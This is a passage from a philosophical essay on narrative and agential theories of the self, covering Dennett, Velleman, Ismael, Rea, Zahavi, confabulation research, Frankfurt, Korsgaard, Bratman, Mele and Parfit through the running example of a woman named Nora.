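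This is plausible for mixed motives, but Dennett's two comparisons do not fit together very well. The distribution of a chair's mass fixes its centre of gravity, and writing about the chair does not change it. Holmes, however, has only the features that Conan Doyle's stories give him. Nora can easily be wrong about her self if it is like a centre of gravity, but she has much less room for error if it is like Holmes, because she is then its author.

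### Velleman's narrator

David Velleman (2020), in *Self to Self*, accepts most of this, including the claim that we make ourselves up, but denies that the result is false. He argues from Dennett's own robot:

1. The robot keeps its story in agreement with its life. When it gets locked in the closet, the story soon mentions it.
2. A robot able to do this could also keep its life in agreement with its story. It could announce "I'm going into the closet" and then go in, partly because it had said so.
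3. Its story would then be one of the causes of its behaviour.
4. A story normally mentions causes, so the robot could add that it is going into the closet partly because it has just said so.
5. That statement would be true. The robot would be describing itself as guided by its own description, and it would be.

Velleman concludes that people do have a central controller, which is the story they tell about themselves. Dennett had denied that there is one, but Velleman thinks one of Dennett's own examples requires it. Dennett suggests that when patients seem to have several personalities, different systems in the brain take turns producing their speech. According to the case reports, however, the patients' walk, handwriting and plans also change. If the systems were independent, one could control the feet while another told the story. Velleman explains why these changes occur together by proposing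 that such a patient's words and actions influence each other.

The story needs only a little influence over behaviour. If one of the robot's programs is sending it to fetch batteries and another is sending it to the library, saying "I'm heading for the library" may settle the choice, because the robot tends to do what it has said. That tendency would not send it somewhere that no other program favoured. The story must also be coherent. A robot that has just reported being frightened in a locked closet would continue more sensibly by breaking down the door than by backing up its hard disk. Similarly, when a waiter offers Nora wine and she says "I don't drink", she is reporting a fact and also making it easier to refuse the next glass.

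Velleman supports this with psychological experiments, some of which have not held up well. In a study that Anthony Greenwald and colleagues published in 1987, about 87 per cent of students asked to predict whether they would vote went on to vote, compared with about 62 per cent of those not asked. Smith, Gerber and Orlich repeated the study with a far larger sample and reported in 2003 that they had found little sign of the effect. Velleman also cites a 1962 experiment in which Stanley Schachter and Jerome Singer gave people adrenaline and found that they acted happy or annoyed depending on how they could explain their racing hearts. Two attempts to repeat it in 1979 found that people mostly disliked unexplained arousal, however the people around them behaved. The idea that people live up to their descriptions of themselves is still believable, but these studies support it only weakly.

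Actions can also agree with a self-image in different ways. Ward (2019), in *Moving Stories*, describes a man who tells himself in the morning that he now goes running more than he goes to the pub, and who remembers this in the evening. He may go for a run because it fits his plans and beliefs, or because it makes a better story. Velleman first treated these motives as the same but later separated them, since a good story can contain gaps and inconsistencies. He thinks the wish for a satisfying story helps explain why people stick with a failing project after years of work. Nora's self-image could similarly keep her at the charity long after she had good reason to leave.

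A self-image can make itself true only where the person has some control over what it describes. Nora may become a little more patient by thinking of herself as patient, but thinking she was born in Leeds will not change her birthplace. Her self-image also does not affect whether she persists, which Velleman treats as a separate matter.

### Ismael's ship

Dennett and Nicholas Humphrey compared the mind to a termite colony. The colony builds mounds and sends out raiding parties as if someone were in charge, but each termite only responds to the others and none has a plan. In *Saving the Baby*, Ismael (2006) agrees that much of what people do is like this, but she thinks a ship steering by a map is a better model for the rest.

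A ship's crew take sightings and instrument readings, and use them to plot the ship's position on a map. An officer or a computer compares that position with the destination and gives an order, such as to head north. The crew carry it out, take new readings, and start again. They do not need to understand where the ship is. Only the map brings the information together, and it lets the ship respond to things beyond the range of its instruments, such as a port two days away. Ismael thinks that people steer by a richer map, which also includes their own thoughts and their past. As she reads Dennett, people draw such a map and reason with it, but other systems control their behaviour without using the results. She doubts that evolution would have produced something that uses so many resources and does so little. She admits that Dennett sometimes gives the inner narrative a much larger role.

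Ismael also explains why it is a mistake to look for the self among the parts of the mind. When the United States Supreme Court announces a ruling, the opinion belongs to the court, not to the spokesperson who reads it out, and there is no extra judge called "we". Similarly, someone who says "I" speaks for the whole system. Hume could not find a self among his perceptions because the self is not a perception.

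She adds that such announcements make themselves true, since the court has not decided until it says so. This is more plausible for decisions than for explanations. Nora may settle what she intends by saying "I'm going to stay sober", but saying "I left the firm on principle" does not determine why she left.

### Rea's characters

In *The Metaphysics of the Narrative Self*, Michael Rea thinks that both sides would benefit from distinguishing a person from that person's selves. A person acts and has experiences. An identity, in Rea's sense, is the content of a story about a person, either the person's own or one that other people share. A self is the character at the centre of such a story. One person can therefore have several selves, as the man called both Clark Kent and Superman does. A label such as "woman" or "tennis player" has too little content to produce a character on its own.

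Rea's view differs from Dennett's, though the two may sound alike, because Rea says that selves, unlike characters in fiction, are "more or less realized in the real world". Similarly, the hero of an honest biography is a character in a book but also resembles someone who actually lived. The distinction also helps Rea with a problem he finds in a later book by Ismael, where she describes the self as the grammatical subject of an inner voice. He objects that a grammatical subject cannot notice anything, and that a theory of persons and selves must include something that can, which in his own theory is the person.

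### Can a story create a self?

Dennett's theory requires characters to be more unified than the brains that produce them. In *Why Narratives Can't Create Selves*, Hiller doubts that they are. He imagines a novel about Eve, who grows up on a farm, studies in the city and travels abroad. Halfway through, the reader learns that "Eve" is the name of two women. In another book, each chapter turns out to be a separate story about a different man called Derek. Using one name throughout therefore does not guarantee a single character. A longer paper, *Identity Problems for Narrative Selves*, adds that a single character does not need a single name either, since the film *I'm Not There* portrays Bob Dylan through six actors playing characters with six names, none of which is his.

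Whether Eve is one character or two seems to depend on what her author intended. But if there are no real selves, no real self wrote Nora's autobiography, and it is hard to see how its author could intend to write about one character rather than two. A defender of Dennett could say that the story is about a single human being, Nora, whose body is easy enough to follow. Hiller replies that this is not enough, because some stories are about one human being with several personalities. If we then require the human being to have a unified mind, we might as well require this of real people and leave out the story.

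He also uses Dennett's example of Holmes's nose to argue against Dennett. We assume that Holmes has two nostrils because real people do. By the same reasoning, if real people have disunified minds, we should assume that the characters in their life stories do too. This argument is less convincing, because Lewis allowed that what is true in a story may depend on what people commonly believe, whether or not they are right. Most people believe that minds are unified, so readers may assume that Holmes's is.

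Hiller's argument about intentions is harder for Dennett to answer, but it is much weaker against Velleman, who does not rely on the unity of a character on the page. Nora's story makes her more unified by changing what she does, as a timetable makes a school day more orderly. A timetable has this effect if people follow it, whether or not its author had a unified mind.

### The minimal self

Another objection is that a story about someone in pain does not itself feel pain. In *Embodied Narratives*, Richard Menary says that his story of being hit on the forearm by a cricket ball is about a subject who feels the pain, and that he is that subject. *Making sense of ourselves* (2016) argues similarly that a person must exist before there can be a self-narrative, and that Dennett hides this problem by using "us" sometimes for human beings and sometimes for fictional characters.

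The Danish philosopher Dan Zahavi has developed this thought most fully, in books such as *Subjectivity and Selfhood* (2005). When Nora tastes coffee and hears a car outside, she is aware of both from the inside, as nobody else is, without having to think about herself. Zahavi calls this first-person character of experience the minimal self. It is not an extra object that she might find by introspection, so Hume's failure to find one does not count against it. It also comes before any self-image, since an image can appear only to someone. This fits with Velleman's comparison of the self-image to a photograph with "This is me" written on the back, since a picture of a person does not itself show whose picture it is.

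R.B. could recall a beach from his childhood without feeling that the memory was his, but he had no doubt that he was the one now recalling it. Similarly, Zahavi says that people with schizophrenia who report having someone else's thoughts in their heads are still aware of those thoughts in a way that nobody else is.

Zahavi's argument is strong against the view that a conscious person is nothing but a story. It has less force against Ismael, whose map can guide a ship without appearing to anybody, and who says that the computer could do without its screen. The argument also establishes very little about whether a subject persists over time. Even if every experience belongs to a subject, Klein could not rule out that one subject might replace another without our noticing.

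### Invented explanations

If people often make up their reasons for acting, this part of the self-image cannot simply be a record of what happened. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which 52 shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings. Forty per cent preferred the pair on the far right and only 12 per cent the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices with theories about what usually makes someone choose, much as an onlooker would.

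Ben Newell and David Shanks argued in 2014 that the shoppers may not have been so badly mistaken. The shoppers probably looked at the stockings from left to right and preferred a later pair if it seemed at least as good as the earlier ones. Position would then affect the choice only through judgments about quality, and quality was what the shoppers mentioned.

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues avoided this problem in 2005 by asking people to explain choices they had not made. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. On some trials the researchers used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected, then asked them why they had chosen it. People noticed no more than 26 per cent of the switches. Some praised features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. Johansson and colleagues call this choice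 blindness.

People had little reason to remember these choices, and they can do better with help. In 2013 Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment, but for some choices an interviewer first guided people through a careful description of how they had chosen. For those choices, people detected 80 per cent of the switches. It seems that people can often learn something about how they chose, but usually don't try.

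The most dramatic invented explanations come from patients whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain to treat epilepsy. In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one of them, P.S., a chicken's claw that only his speaking left hemisphere could see and a snowy scene that only his right hemisphere could see. When they asked him to choose matching pictures, his right hand pointed to a chicken and his left to a shovel. He explained that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

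Gazzaniga thinks a system in the left hemisphere does this in everybody. Dennett relies on his work and describes another trick such patients have used. A patient feels a pencil with his left hand but cannot name it, because the information goes to the right hemisphere. He then presses the point into his palm. Pain signals reach both hemispheres, so the left one receives the information that the object is sharp, and the patient can start guessing what it is.

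There have been few such patients, and they may not all be alike. In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues tested two who could report, with either hand or in words, whether and where a shape had appeared on either side of their vision, but could not compare shapes on opposite sides. This casts doubt on the idea that the operation always cuts one half of the brain off from what the other sees. P.S.'s remark about the shed is also only one answer from a man with an unusual brain, so it is weak evidence about how often other people invent their reasons.

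An invented explanation can also change the person who gives it. In an experiment that Thomas Strandberg and colleagues published in 2018, 140 people answered questions about political issues, and the researchers secretly reversed some of their answers. The participants corrected only about half of the reversals. Their opinions moved towards the false answers and were still different a week later. The shift was considerably larger among people asked to give arguments for the views they had never held. A second experiment with 232 people produced the same results. This is better evidence for Velleman than the studies he cites, because a false statement about what someone believed became, to some extent, true.

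### Being wrong about oneself

For Hume, everyone who believes in a lasting self is mistaken. Nora makes a further, smaller mistake about her bundle of perceptions if she thinks she is rarely angry when they include a good deal of anger. Krishnamurti cared less about accuracy. In 1971, when someone in his audience suggested replacing badly distorted images with less distorted ones, he replied that life was too short. For him, the mistake is to take any image for the thinker, whether flattering or fair.

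Dennett has more trouble than Velleman explaining error. He holds that the determinate parts of the past cannot be undone, so Nora cannot make it true that she never worked at the tax firm. But if an invented motive fits everything else about her, he recognises no hidden fact that could show it to be false. On Velleman's theory, such a motive may still be false. Even if people go on to hold the opinions they defended by mistake, they did not hold them when they filled in the form, and a self-image can make itself true only from the time a person adopts it.

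On Ismael's view, a mistaken self-image is still Nora's self-model, in the way that an inaccurate map is still a map, but it guides her badly. If she thinks she can safely have one drink, she may find that she is wrong, just as a ship may run aground where its chart shows deep water.

Rea tries to allow for error inside the story. His example is Frank, an alcoholic who believes he has his drinking under control. Frank knows how much he drank on particular nights, remembers missing deadlines, and has noticed how his friends look at him. A perceptive reader of his story would conclude that he is an alcoholic, just as readers often see through the narrator of a novel. Rea distinguishes Frank's autobiographical self, the character Frank recognises in his story, from his true self, the character the perceptive reader would see.

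The method fails if the story contains no clues. Rea's other example is Fred, a psychiatric patient who is completely convinced that he is Napoleon. Rea denies that Fred's true self could be identical with Napoleon, but accepts that a love of France and even being a great conqueror might be part of who Fred really is. Schechtman's reality constraint would exclude his being a great conqueror, which seems better.

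The clues may also be missing because a self-image affects what people remember. Harrelson (2016), in *Narrative Identity and Diachronic Self-Knowledge*, cites psychological research suggesting that we recall events more easily when they suit our idea of ourselves. A woman who sees herself as independent will remember the times she refused help. Those memories are poor evidence that she is independent, because she would have them whether or not she was. Harrelson concludes that we have no special authority about our own pasts, and that we learn about them by telling stories that other people can correct. Nora may remember that she was unhappy during her years at the firm and hardly knew it, while her brother, who had dinner with her most Fridays, remembers that she was having a wonderful time.

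## The self as an agent

Velleman thinks that the story Nora tells about herself is one of the causes of what she does, along with her desires, beliefs and habits. In principle, a psychologist could list all of these states and every link between them, from her first doubts about the tax firm to her letter of resignation. A theory of psychological continuity requires nothing more. But some philosophers object that the list would not explain what it is for Nora, and not just some state within her, to resign.

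### The missing agent

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, the standard theory says that an agent's mental states and events make an action intentional by causing it. For example, Nora wants to do useful work and believes that she must first leave the firm. This desire and belief cause an intention, which causes her fingers to type a resignation letter. Velleman (1992), in *What Happens When Someone Acts?*, objects that nobody does anything in this account, because the events happen inside Nora but she takes no part in them. He calls this the problem "of finding an agent at work amid the workings of the mind".

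Velleman thinks the standard theory describes well only behaviour in which the person does not fully take part. In his example, someone meets an old friend to settle a small disagreement. The friend's remarks annoy him, he raises his voice, and they part as enemies. Later he realises that his grievances had hardened into a resolve to end the friendship, and that this resolve had caused his harsh words. Mental states of the sort the theory requires produced what he said, yet he may feel that his resentment was speaking, not he. An addict who injects heroin knowing it would be better to resist may feel much the same.

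Velleman looks for a mental state, rather than a soul that causes actions, to play the agent's role of weighing motives and siding with some of them. The agent must be unable to stand back from this state and judge it, because otherwise something else would be doing the judging. His candidate is the desire to act in accordance with reasons. If Nora asks whether this desire is a good one to act on, she is asking for reasons, so the desire is already moving her. When it adds its force to the motive that her reasons favour, Nora herself is acting. In a later reply to critics, *Discussion on The Possibility of Practical Reason*, he says that people can act on motives without acting for a reason, since being moved by something is different from responding to it as a justification.

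One could object that this desire is just another state within Nora. Velleman can answer that Nora digests her lunch even though her stomach does the digesting. But Nora might feel estranged from her own reasonableness, for example if it kept her at the tax firm for years, and digestion involves no similar conflict.

*Agency and Alienation* maintains that Velleman's problem arises only because the standard theory locates causes in the wrong place. An action is an event of someone's doing something, so anyone who has picked out Nora's typing of the letter has already picked out Nora. In the paper's example, a woman called Jane has a detailed account of the nerve impulses that move an arm, but the account never mentions the person whose arm it is. Jane can understand how the arm comes to move, but she will find no one in the account who raises it. The paper suggests instead that someone raises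 her arm intentionally if she tries to, if in trying she exercises her capacity to raise it, and if it rises because she tries. The paper acknowledges that this is circular, because it relies on her capacity to do the very thing being explained.

The proposal seems right about ordinary actions, and it suits animalists, who can say that the missing agent is the human being. By itself, though, it does not distinguish the addict from anyone else, because she also exercises her capacity to move her arm.

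### Endorsement

Harry Frankfurt proposed a way to draw this distinction in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as to take a drug. People also have desires about their desires. One kind, a second-order volition, is a desire that a particular first-order desire move you to act. When Nora feels the urge to make a cruel joke, she also wants a different desire to move her to act.

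Frankfurt compares two addicts whose craving for the drug is equally strong. The unwilling addict also wants to abstain, and wants that desire to prevail. When he takes the drug, a force he does not regard as his own defeats him. The other addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, may also have conflicting desires but does not care which wins. Frankfurt thinks that animals and very young children are wantons, and that a being without second-order volitions, meaning desires about which of its desires should prevail, is not a person. Such a being still exists over time, so this definition concerns what it is to be a person who acts, not how long a being persists.

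Second-order volitions are a form of endorsement, an agent's reflective acceptance of a desire or value as one to act on. In *Free Agency* (1975), Gary Watson objected that they are only more desires. Someone could have second-order desires and not care which of them prevailed. If Nora's wish to be kinder counts as her own only because she has a third-order desire in its favour, that desire needs a fourth-order one to support it, and so on without end. If the series can stop at the second level, it is unclear why it could not stop at the first.

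Frankfurt's early answer was that a person can commit herself to a desire so decisively that no question about it remains at any higher level. In 1987 he compared this to checking a sum. Someone who gets the same total twice can stop without being arbitrary if she is confident that further checks would agree. He later added that she must be satisfied with the desire, meaning that she has no active wish to change it. But Michael Bratman pointed out that a person too depressed to question anything has no such wish either. Frankfurt seems to have described how people stop questioning their desires without showing why stopping makes a desire theirs.

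### One body, one life

Parfit's theory is open to the complaint that it leaves out the agent, since it treats a life as a series of connected events. In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989), Korsgaard grants for the sake of argument that no deep fact makes her the same subject of experience as whoever will occupy her body in the future, but argues that she still has practical reasons to regard herself as the same agent.

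Korsgaard starts with what unifies a person at a single moment. Nora now has a sore foot, a deadline and a wish to go to a Quaker meeting, and we can ask what makes these all belong to one person. Korsgaard imagines the two hemispheres of a brain disagreeing about what to do and each sending its own orders to the limbs. Something like this once happened to a man after surgeons disconnected his hemispheres. He reached out to hug his wife with one hand and tried to push her away with the other. If the hemispheres cannot agree, neither gets anything done. Nora likewise has to settle on one course of action, because she has only one body to act with.

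Nora can't deliberate by waiting to see which desire is strongest, even if the strongest one will determine what she does. While she is making up her mind, she has to think of herself as something over and above her desires that chooses between them for reasons. Korsgaard concludes that Nora must identify with some principle or way of choosing. This is only how anyone has to see herself when deciding what to do, so it doesn't require a separate thing inside Nora.

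So far the argument applies only to the present. Nora's body will last, but it could still house a succession of agents, each unified for a moment. Korsgaard replies that the things we choose take time. A career or a friendship takes years, and even a trivial action extends some way into the future. If Nora is studying charity law tonight because she is going to practise it, she already identifies with the woman who will practise it. Korsgaard therefore thinks that the idea of a merely present self has no clear content. She writes that "you are one continuing person because you have one life to lead", which reverses the usual view that someone leads one life because she is one person.

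Korsgaard compares a person to a state. Parfit had compared persons to nations, which exist because people live together in certain ways on a territory. A nation becomes a state when its citizens adopt a way of settling conflicts and making plans. The state is not a separate thing underlying the citizens, but they may have an overwhelming need for one. The need to form a single agent is even greater for mental functions that share a body.

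Korsgaard's account also changes which psychological links count most. On Parfit's list, a belief that Nora picked up at six and has never examined connects her to her past as much as one she reached by argument. Korsgaard gives more weight to "authorial" links, which run through a person's own decisions or her endorsement of what she already thinks. These links can survive drastic change, as long as the person brought the change about herself or is responsible for the reactions that led to it. Someone might even overcome cowardice by surgery and remain the same agent, provided she chose the operation because she sincerely wanted to be brave. On this view, Nora's conversion does not threaten her identity, but the same change would if a surgeon had imposed it on her.

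### Must we believe it, and is it true?

In *Personal Identity and Practical Reason*, Jonny Anomaly (2008) doubts that the argument extends to a whole life. A good friendship may last some months and a rewarding project a few weeks. If projects unify an agent, they do so only while they last, and Parfit could accept that. Anomaly also rejects the idea that successive agents in one body would cooperate for mutual benefit, because later agents cannot repay earlier ones. Korsgaard herself calls this way of putting it misleading. Anomaly agrees that anyone who makes a plan presumes that she, or at least someone very closely connected to her, will be there to carry it out, but he does not think this shows that the presumption is correct.

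Korsgaard relies on Kant's idea that we can view ourselves from two standpoints. We take the theoretical standpoint when we explain behaviour and treat people as part of nature, and the practical standpoint when we decide what to do and must regard ourselves as the source of our actions. She thinks both are legitimate. Anomaly argues that this leads to contradiction, because Picasso at 75 is the same person as Picasso at 25 from the practical standpoint but not from the theoretical one. Korsgaard could avoid this by saying that truth depends on standpoint, but then nobody could ever describe people as they really are.

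This objection seems to mistake what Parfit and Korsgaard disagree about. Parfit would normally say that the two Picassos were the same person, since overlapping chains of psychological connections joined them. He denied only that this was a deep fact that mattered in itself. Korsgaard does not need a second kind of truth to reply that the fact matters to agents anyway.

Anomaly is more convincing when he argues that practical thinking depends on theoretical beliefs. If I am deciding which train to take to Brooklyn, I need to know where the trains go, and I cannot find that out by deliberating. Similarly, someone choosing between an aeroplane and Parfit's teletransporter needs to know whether she would survive the scanner, and seeing herself as an agent with a long future does not help her find out.

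Simon Blackburn defended a position close to Korsgaard's, with reservations, in *Has Kant Refuted Parfit?* (1997). As Anomaly reports, Blackburn thinks that when we ask what to do we cannot help regarding our identity as determinate, even if we accept that in theory it comes in degrees. When he wonders whether to show guests his holiday slides or offer them a drink, he is deciding what will happen, not predicting it. However, he asks how to reconcile the practical and theoretical standpoints when they disagree, and how anyone could explain why the practical one comes first without stepping outside it. In a later book he dismisses the idea that a person who deliberates can stand apart from her desires and ambitions as a "Kantian fantasy". This counts directly against Korsgaard's claim that something over and above the desires does the choosing, although she could reply that she was describing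 only how things must seem.

Anomaly thinks one counterexample refutes Blackburn's claim about what we cannot help believing. A man diagnosed with Alzheimer's disease may come to see his survival as a matter of degree and bear this in mind while deciding what to do now.

The regress that troubled Frankfurt also arises for Korsgaard. *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency*, a review of her 2009 book *Self-Constitution*, examines her argument that an agent must identify with a principle and not merely with a desire. Nora can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it, but she can also step back from a principle and see it as one more force at work in her. Korsgaard answers that some principles are part of what it is to act, so nobody needs a further reason to adopt them. The review objects that her argument was supposed to establish this and so cannot assume it. It recalls Frankfurt's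 example of a mother who decides that the reasons favour giving up her child for adoption, then finds she cannot bring herself to sign the papers. The mother is not following a principle, yet hardly anything she could do would be more her own.

### Treating oneself as someone else

In *Diversity in unity*, Schechtman (2007) accepts that people become unified agents partly by thinking of themselves as such, but she denies that this removes the divisions within a life. Her main example is Leonard, the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form lasting memories and forgets what he is doing every seven minutes or so. He uses notes, labelled photographs and tattoos to keep up his search for the man he believes killed his wife. He could not carry out this plan within a single seven-minute stretch, so he has to think of himself as someone who suffered the loss and will one day avenge it. Thinking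 of himself this way gives his life an order it would otherwise lack.

Leonard briefs his future self as he would a colleague, and sometimes treats him as an opponent. Near the end of the film, he learns that his search is pointless, but arranges his notes so that he will forget this and carry on, because his life would fall apart without the search. Schechtman thinks Korsgaard might not count this as proper agency, since Leonard is avoiding reasons instead of responding to them. Schechtman's own account requires only that an agent be able to coordinate his actions over time, as Leonard is.

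She thinks the rest of us are in a milder version of his position. I can decide what to do now with one choice, but to decide what to do next month, I have to choose today and again when the time comes. So we manage our later selves as we might manage someone else, by forming routines, leaving the car at home before a party, or asking a friend to ration our cigarettes.

Schechtman draws on the psychiatrist George Ainslie, who argues that we value a reward in inverse proportion to its delay. Suppose that, before her conversion, Nora gives a drink a value of 50 and a clear head twelve hours later a value of 100, and divides each by one plus the number of hours she must wait. A day before the party, the drink is worth 50/25 = 2 and the clear head 100/37 ≈ 2.7, so she plans to stay sober. When the waiter arrives with the drink, it is worth 50 and the clear head only 100/13 ≈ 7.7, so her preference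 reverses even though only the time has changed. Ainslie thinks people resist by making one choice for all such occasions. Each evening's restraint is worthwhile only if it makes later restraint more likely, so the Noras of different evenings are like people who will each keep a bargain only if the others do.

Schechtman describes the conflict as one between Nora as she is this evening and Nora as an extended whole, and says that Nora is both. She adds that the evening's interests should sometimes take priority, since a life with no room for them would be too rigid. This is more believable than Korsgaard's picture of a self that reason ideally makes whole, but it does not explain what makes Leonard persist. If a stranger found his notes and took up the hunt, the hunt would be as coordinated as before, and the stranger would not be Leonard. Leonard's tattoos work because he wakes up in the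 same body.

### Plans and policies

Bratman explains in more detail how an agent coordinates her life. Suppose that in March Nora decides to visit her brother in Leeds in May. She will then have to settle further details in time, such as which train to take. When a friend invites her to a concert that weekend, she declines without reconsidering the visit. Bratman argues that intentions can guide her in this way only if they are fairly stable and consistent with one another. A policy does the same for a whole class of occasions, as Nora's policy of not drinking does for every party.

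Parfit counts the link between an intention and the act that carries it out as one kind of psychological connection, and he takes such connections as given. Bratman thinks that agents create them. In a passage that Schechtman quotes, he says that plans and policies exist partly to produce such links, which help to organise what someone does over time. If Nora had drifted out of the firm without deciding anything, there would have been fewer psychological connections between Nora in March and Nora in June.

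Bratman uses this to answer Watson's question of why one desire should represent a person's standpoint more than another. Some policies are about what to treat as a reason. For example, Nora may have a policy of giving no weight to her wish to win arguments. According to Bratman, such a policy represents her standpoint because it helps unify her life over time, so it does not need a still higher desire to support it.

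This stops the regress less arbitrarily than Frankfurt's theory does, but a policy can still guide a person who no longer believes in it. Years after leaving the firm, Nora may catch herself following its rule of never admitting a mistake in writing. Bratman therefore also requires that she be satisfied with the policy, in roughly Frankfurt's sense. But her life would be just as orderly under the rule she disowns, so a policy's authority cannot come only from its role in organising her life.

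Plans also cannot be all that connects a person to her past. Nora's conversion overturned most of her policies within a year, and none of the lawyer's plans led to it, but her memories and her fondness for her brother continued. Nora can also keep a plan until May only if something in her lasts that long to store it.

### Intending what someone else will do

Butler's followers argued that memory presupposes identity, because I can remember only my own experiences. Intention seems to have the same feature. Nora can hope that her brother will quit smoking, or try to make him quit, but she can't intend his quitting, only her own. If she intends in March to quit in June, she seems to assume that the person who quits will be her. A theory that used intentions to explain identity would then be circular. Korsgaard comes close to accepting this when she says that in choosing careers and friendships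 we "both presuppose and construct" our continuing identity.

Parfit's answer in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) copies Shoemaker's treatment of memory. He defines a quasi-intention as a state just like an intention, except that the person who carries it out may be someone else. Suppose, in a case of fission, Nora knows that surgeons will put her two hemispheres into different bodies. She can decide that Lefty will go back to the charity and that Righty will travel. She doesn't have to persuade them, the way she would have to persuade her brother, because each wakes up with the decision already made and will carry it out unless she changes her mind.

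Lefty's freedom to reconsider does not show that Nora cannot settle what Lefty will do, because the Nora of next month is free to reconsider too, as Schechtman's remarks about willing for the future make clear. Intending therefore seems no harder to describe without assuming identity than remembering was. It may even be easier, because a quasi-memory can mislead someone about who had an experience, whereas Nora knows exactly what is going to happen to her.

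By Korsgaard's argument, Lefty and Righty are two agents after the operation as soon as they have to act, because each has her own body and nothing forces them to agree. Korsgaard also discusses Thomas Nagel's imagined people, whom a machine replaces every year with a replica made of new matter. She would count such a series as one person, since it could carry out plans and keep its friends. But she denies that several copies existing at once would be a single person, because they would not necessarily lead a common life. She also allows for agents of different sizes, so Lefty and Righty could act together as a married couple or a firm does, without becoming one woman again.

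It is harder to say what the argument implies for Nora beforehand. Her plans extend to both patients, and each will take them up as readily as she would have. If identifying with the person who will carry out one's plans is enough to make one a continuing agent, Nora continues as both. That is impossible if continuing means being identical with each. Korsgaard could say that Nora has only one life to lead, and that planning for two is more like providing for one's daughters. But a mother has to leave her daughters instructions and hope they follow them, and Nora does not. So planning seems to require only a close successor, who need not be oneself. Korsgaard's argument began as a reply to Parfit, but this result lends some support to his view that identity is not what matters.

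### Ann and Beth

Whether a desire or policy is someone's own may depend on how she came to have it. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Alfred Mele describes two philosophers in the same department. Ann works extremely hard, and her devotion to philosophy comes from years of thinking about how she wants to live. Beth is just as talented but works fewer hours because she values other things too. The dean wants her to work more, so without her knowledge he hires brainwashers, who erase her competing values and implant a set just like Ann's. Beth wakes up eager to work. When she reflects on her new priorities, she endorses them completely, and she could not now give them up.

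On Frankfurt's theory, Beth's desires are as much her own as Ann's are. She has the same first-order desires as Ann, wants them to move her, and is fully satisfied with them. The brainwashers could also have given her Ann's policies, which would organise her weeks as they do Ann's. Any theory based only on the present structure of someone's mind therefore gives the same result for both women. Mele thinks this result is mistaken, and that Beth's new values are not her own in the way Ann's are.

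Beth is still the same woman, with the same office and almost all of the same memories, so Mele asks whether her values are her own, not whether she persists, as in Williams's experiments. He answers with a condition on history, which a value meets if the person did not acquire it through a process that bypassed her capacity to control her own mental life. The condition only rules out such processes. It does not require anyone to have built her character from nothing, which would be impossible.

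Frankfurt kept his position when he replied to a similar objection in 2002. He argued that a manipulator could give someone a whole new character, and that the person would then be responsible for what she did with it. Circumstances beyond our control shape all of us, he said, and it makes no difference whether they include another person's scheme. He is right that a scheme makes no difference by itself, since Beth's values would be no more her own if lightning had rearranged them. But this does not answer Mele's objection, which concerns what the process bypassed, and lightning would bypass it too.

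A duplicate of Ann is a better case for Frankfurt. Suppose a machine produces one who shares her love of philosophy. The duplicate has never decided anything, so views that require the right kind of past imply that none of her values are her own, which seems harsh once she is at work and arguing with her colleagues. Mele's negative condition seems to avoid this implication, since the duplicate had no earlier capacities for anyone to bypass. But Mele then has to explain why Beth would be better off if the brainwashers had destroyed her and built a new philosopher in her place.

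That result is less strange than it sounds, because part of the wrong done to Beth is that she already had values and would have defended them. John Christman proposed in 1991 that a desire is someone's own if she would not have resisted the process that produced it, had she been paying attention. The old Beth would certainly have resisted. The new Beth may be grateful to the dean, but her gratitude comes from the values in question, so it isn't evidence that they are her own.

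### How upbringing differs

If implanted values are not one's own, it may seem that nobody's values are, because children do not choose their upbringing. Nora's parents praised her only when she came top of the class, which conditioned her, in the looser sense of the word, to be ambitious. She had no more say in this than Beth had in what happened to her.

Upbringing differs from Beth's case in at least two ways, though neither difference is absolute. A small child has few settled values and little capacity to assess them, so her parents are not overriding judgments she has already made. Upbringing also usually works through the abilities it develops. Nora could ask why winning mattered, notice that her brother managed without it, and eventually give up most of her ambition. Beth cannot shed her values, and nothing she had learned or thought about led her to them.

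An upbringing can lack both features. Parents who punish every question until their daughter cannot imagine leaving the family's sect may leave her in much the same position as Beth. That seems a good reason to judge a history by how it affected someone's ability to reflect, whether the method was praise, fear or surgery. It also means that ownership comes in degrees. Beth might spend ten years testing her devotion to philosophy against illness and boredom. If she became able to give it up but did not, it would be more her own than on the first morning. A defender of present structure can welcome this, because the ability she gained would be part of her present structure. But we would have to mention the dean to explain why she lacked ownership on that first morning.

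Korsgaard makes a similar distinction between changing oneself and being changed from outside, though she leaves open what to say about someone who changes drastically after a tragedy. Many real changes are like that. For example, a man who becomes bitter after his child dies hasn't been brainwashed, but he hasn't decided to become bitter either.

### Binding a later self

In the cases so far, someone else interferes with a person's values. Parfit describes a man who wants to protect his values from himself, in an example that first appears in *Later selves and moral principles* (1973). A young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in several years. He means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that only his wife's consent can revoke. He asks her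 to promise never to consent, even if he begs her. If he loses his ideals, he tells her, she is to think that he has ceased to exist and that the man begging her is only his later self.

The Russian does lose his ideals, and in middle age he asks his wife to revoke the document. Normally the person who received a promise can release the one who made it. Suppose you promise never to give me cigarettes, however much I plead. You may ignore my pleading, but only because addiction clouds my judgment. The Russian's judgment is clear, but Parfit thinks his wife may still feel bound, because her husband is at most a later self of the young man she made her promise to, and that young man is no longer there to release her.

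Parfit compares talk of successive selves to dividing a country's history into periods, which can be more accurate than saying only that it was the same country throughout. He thinks such talk makes sense when the psychological connections between the parts of a life have become weak. He does not mean that someone has literally died, but he says it is plausible that a promise binds only the self who makes it. On this view, I can promise to help you and all your later selves, but it is less clear that I can promise on behalf of my own later selves.

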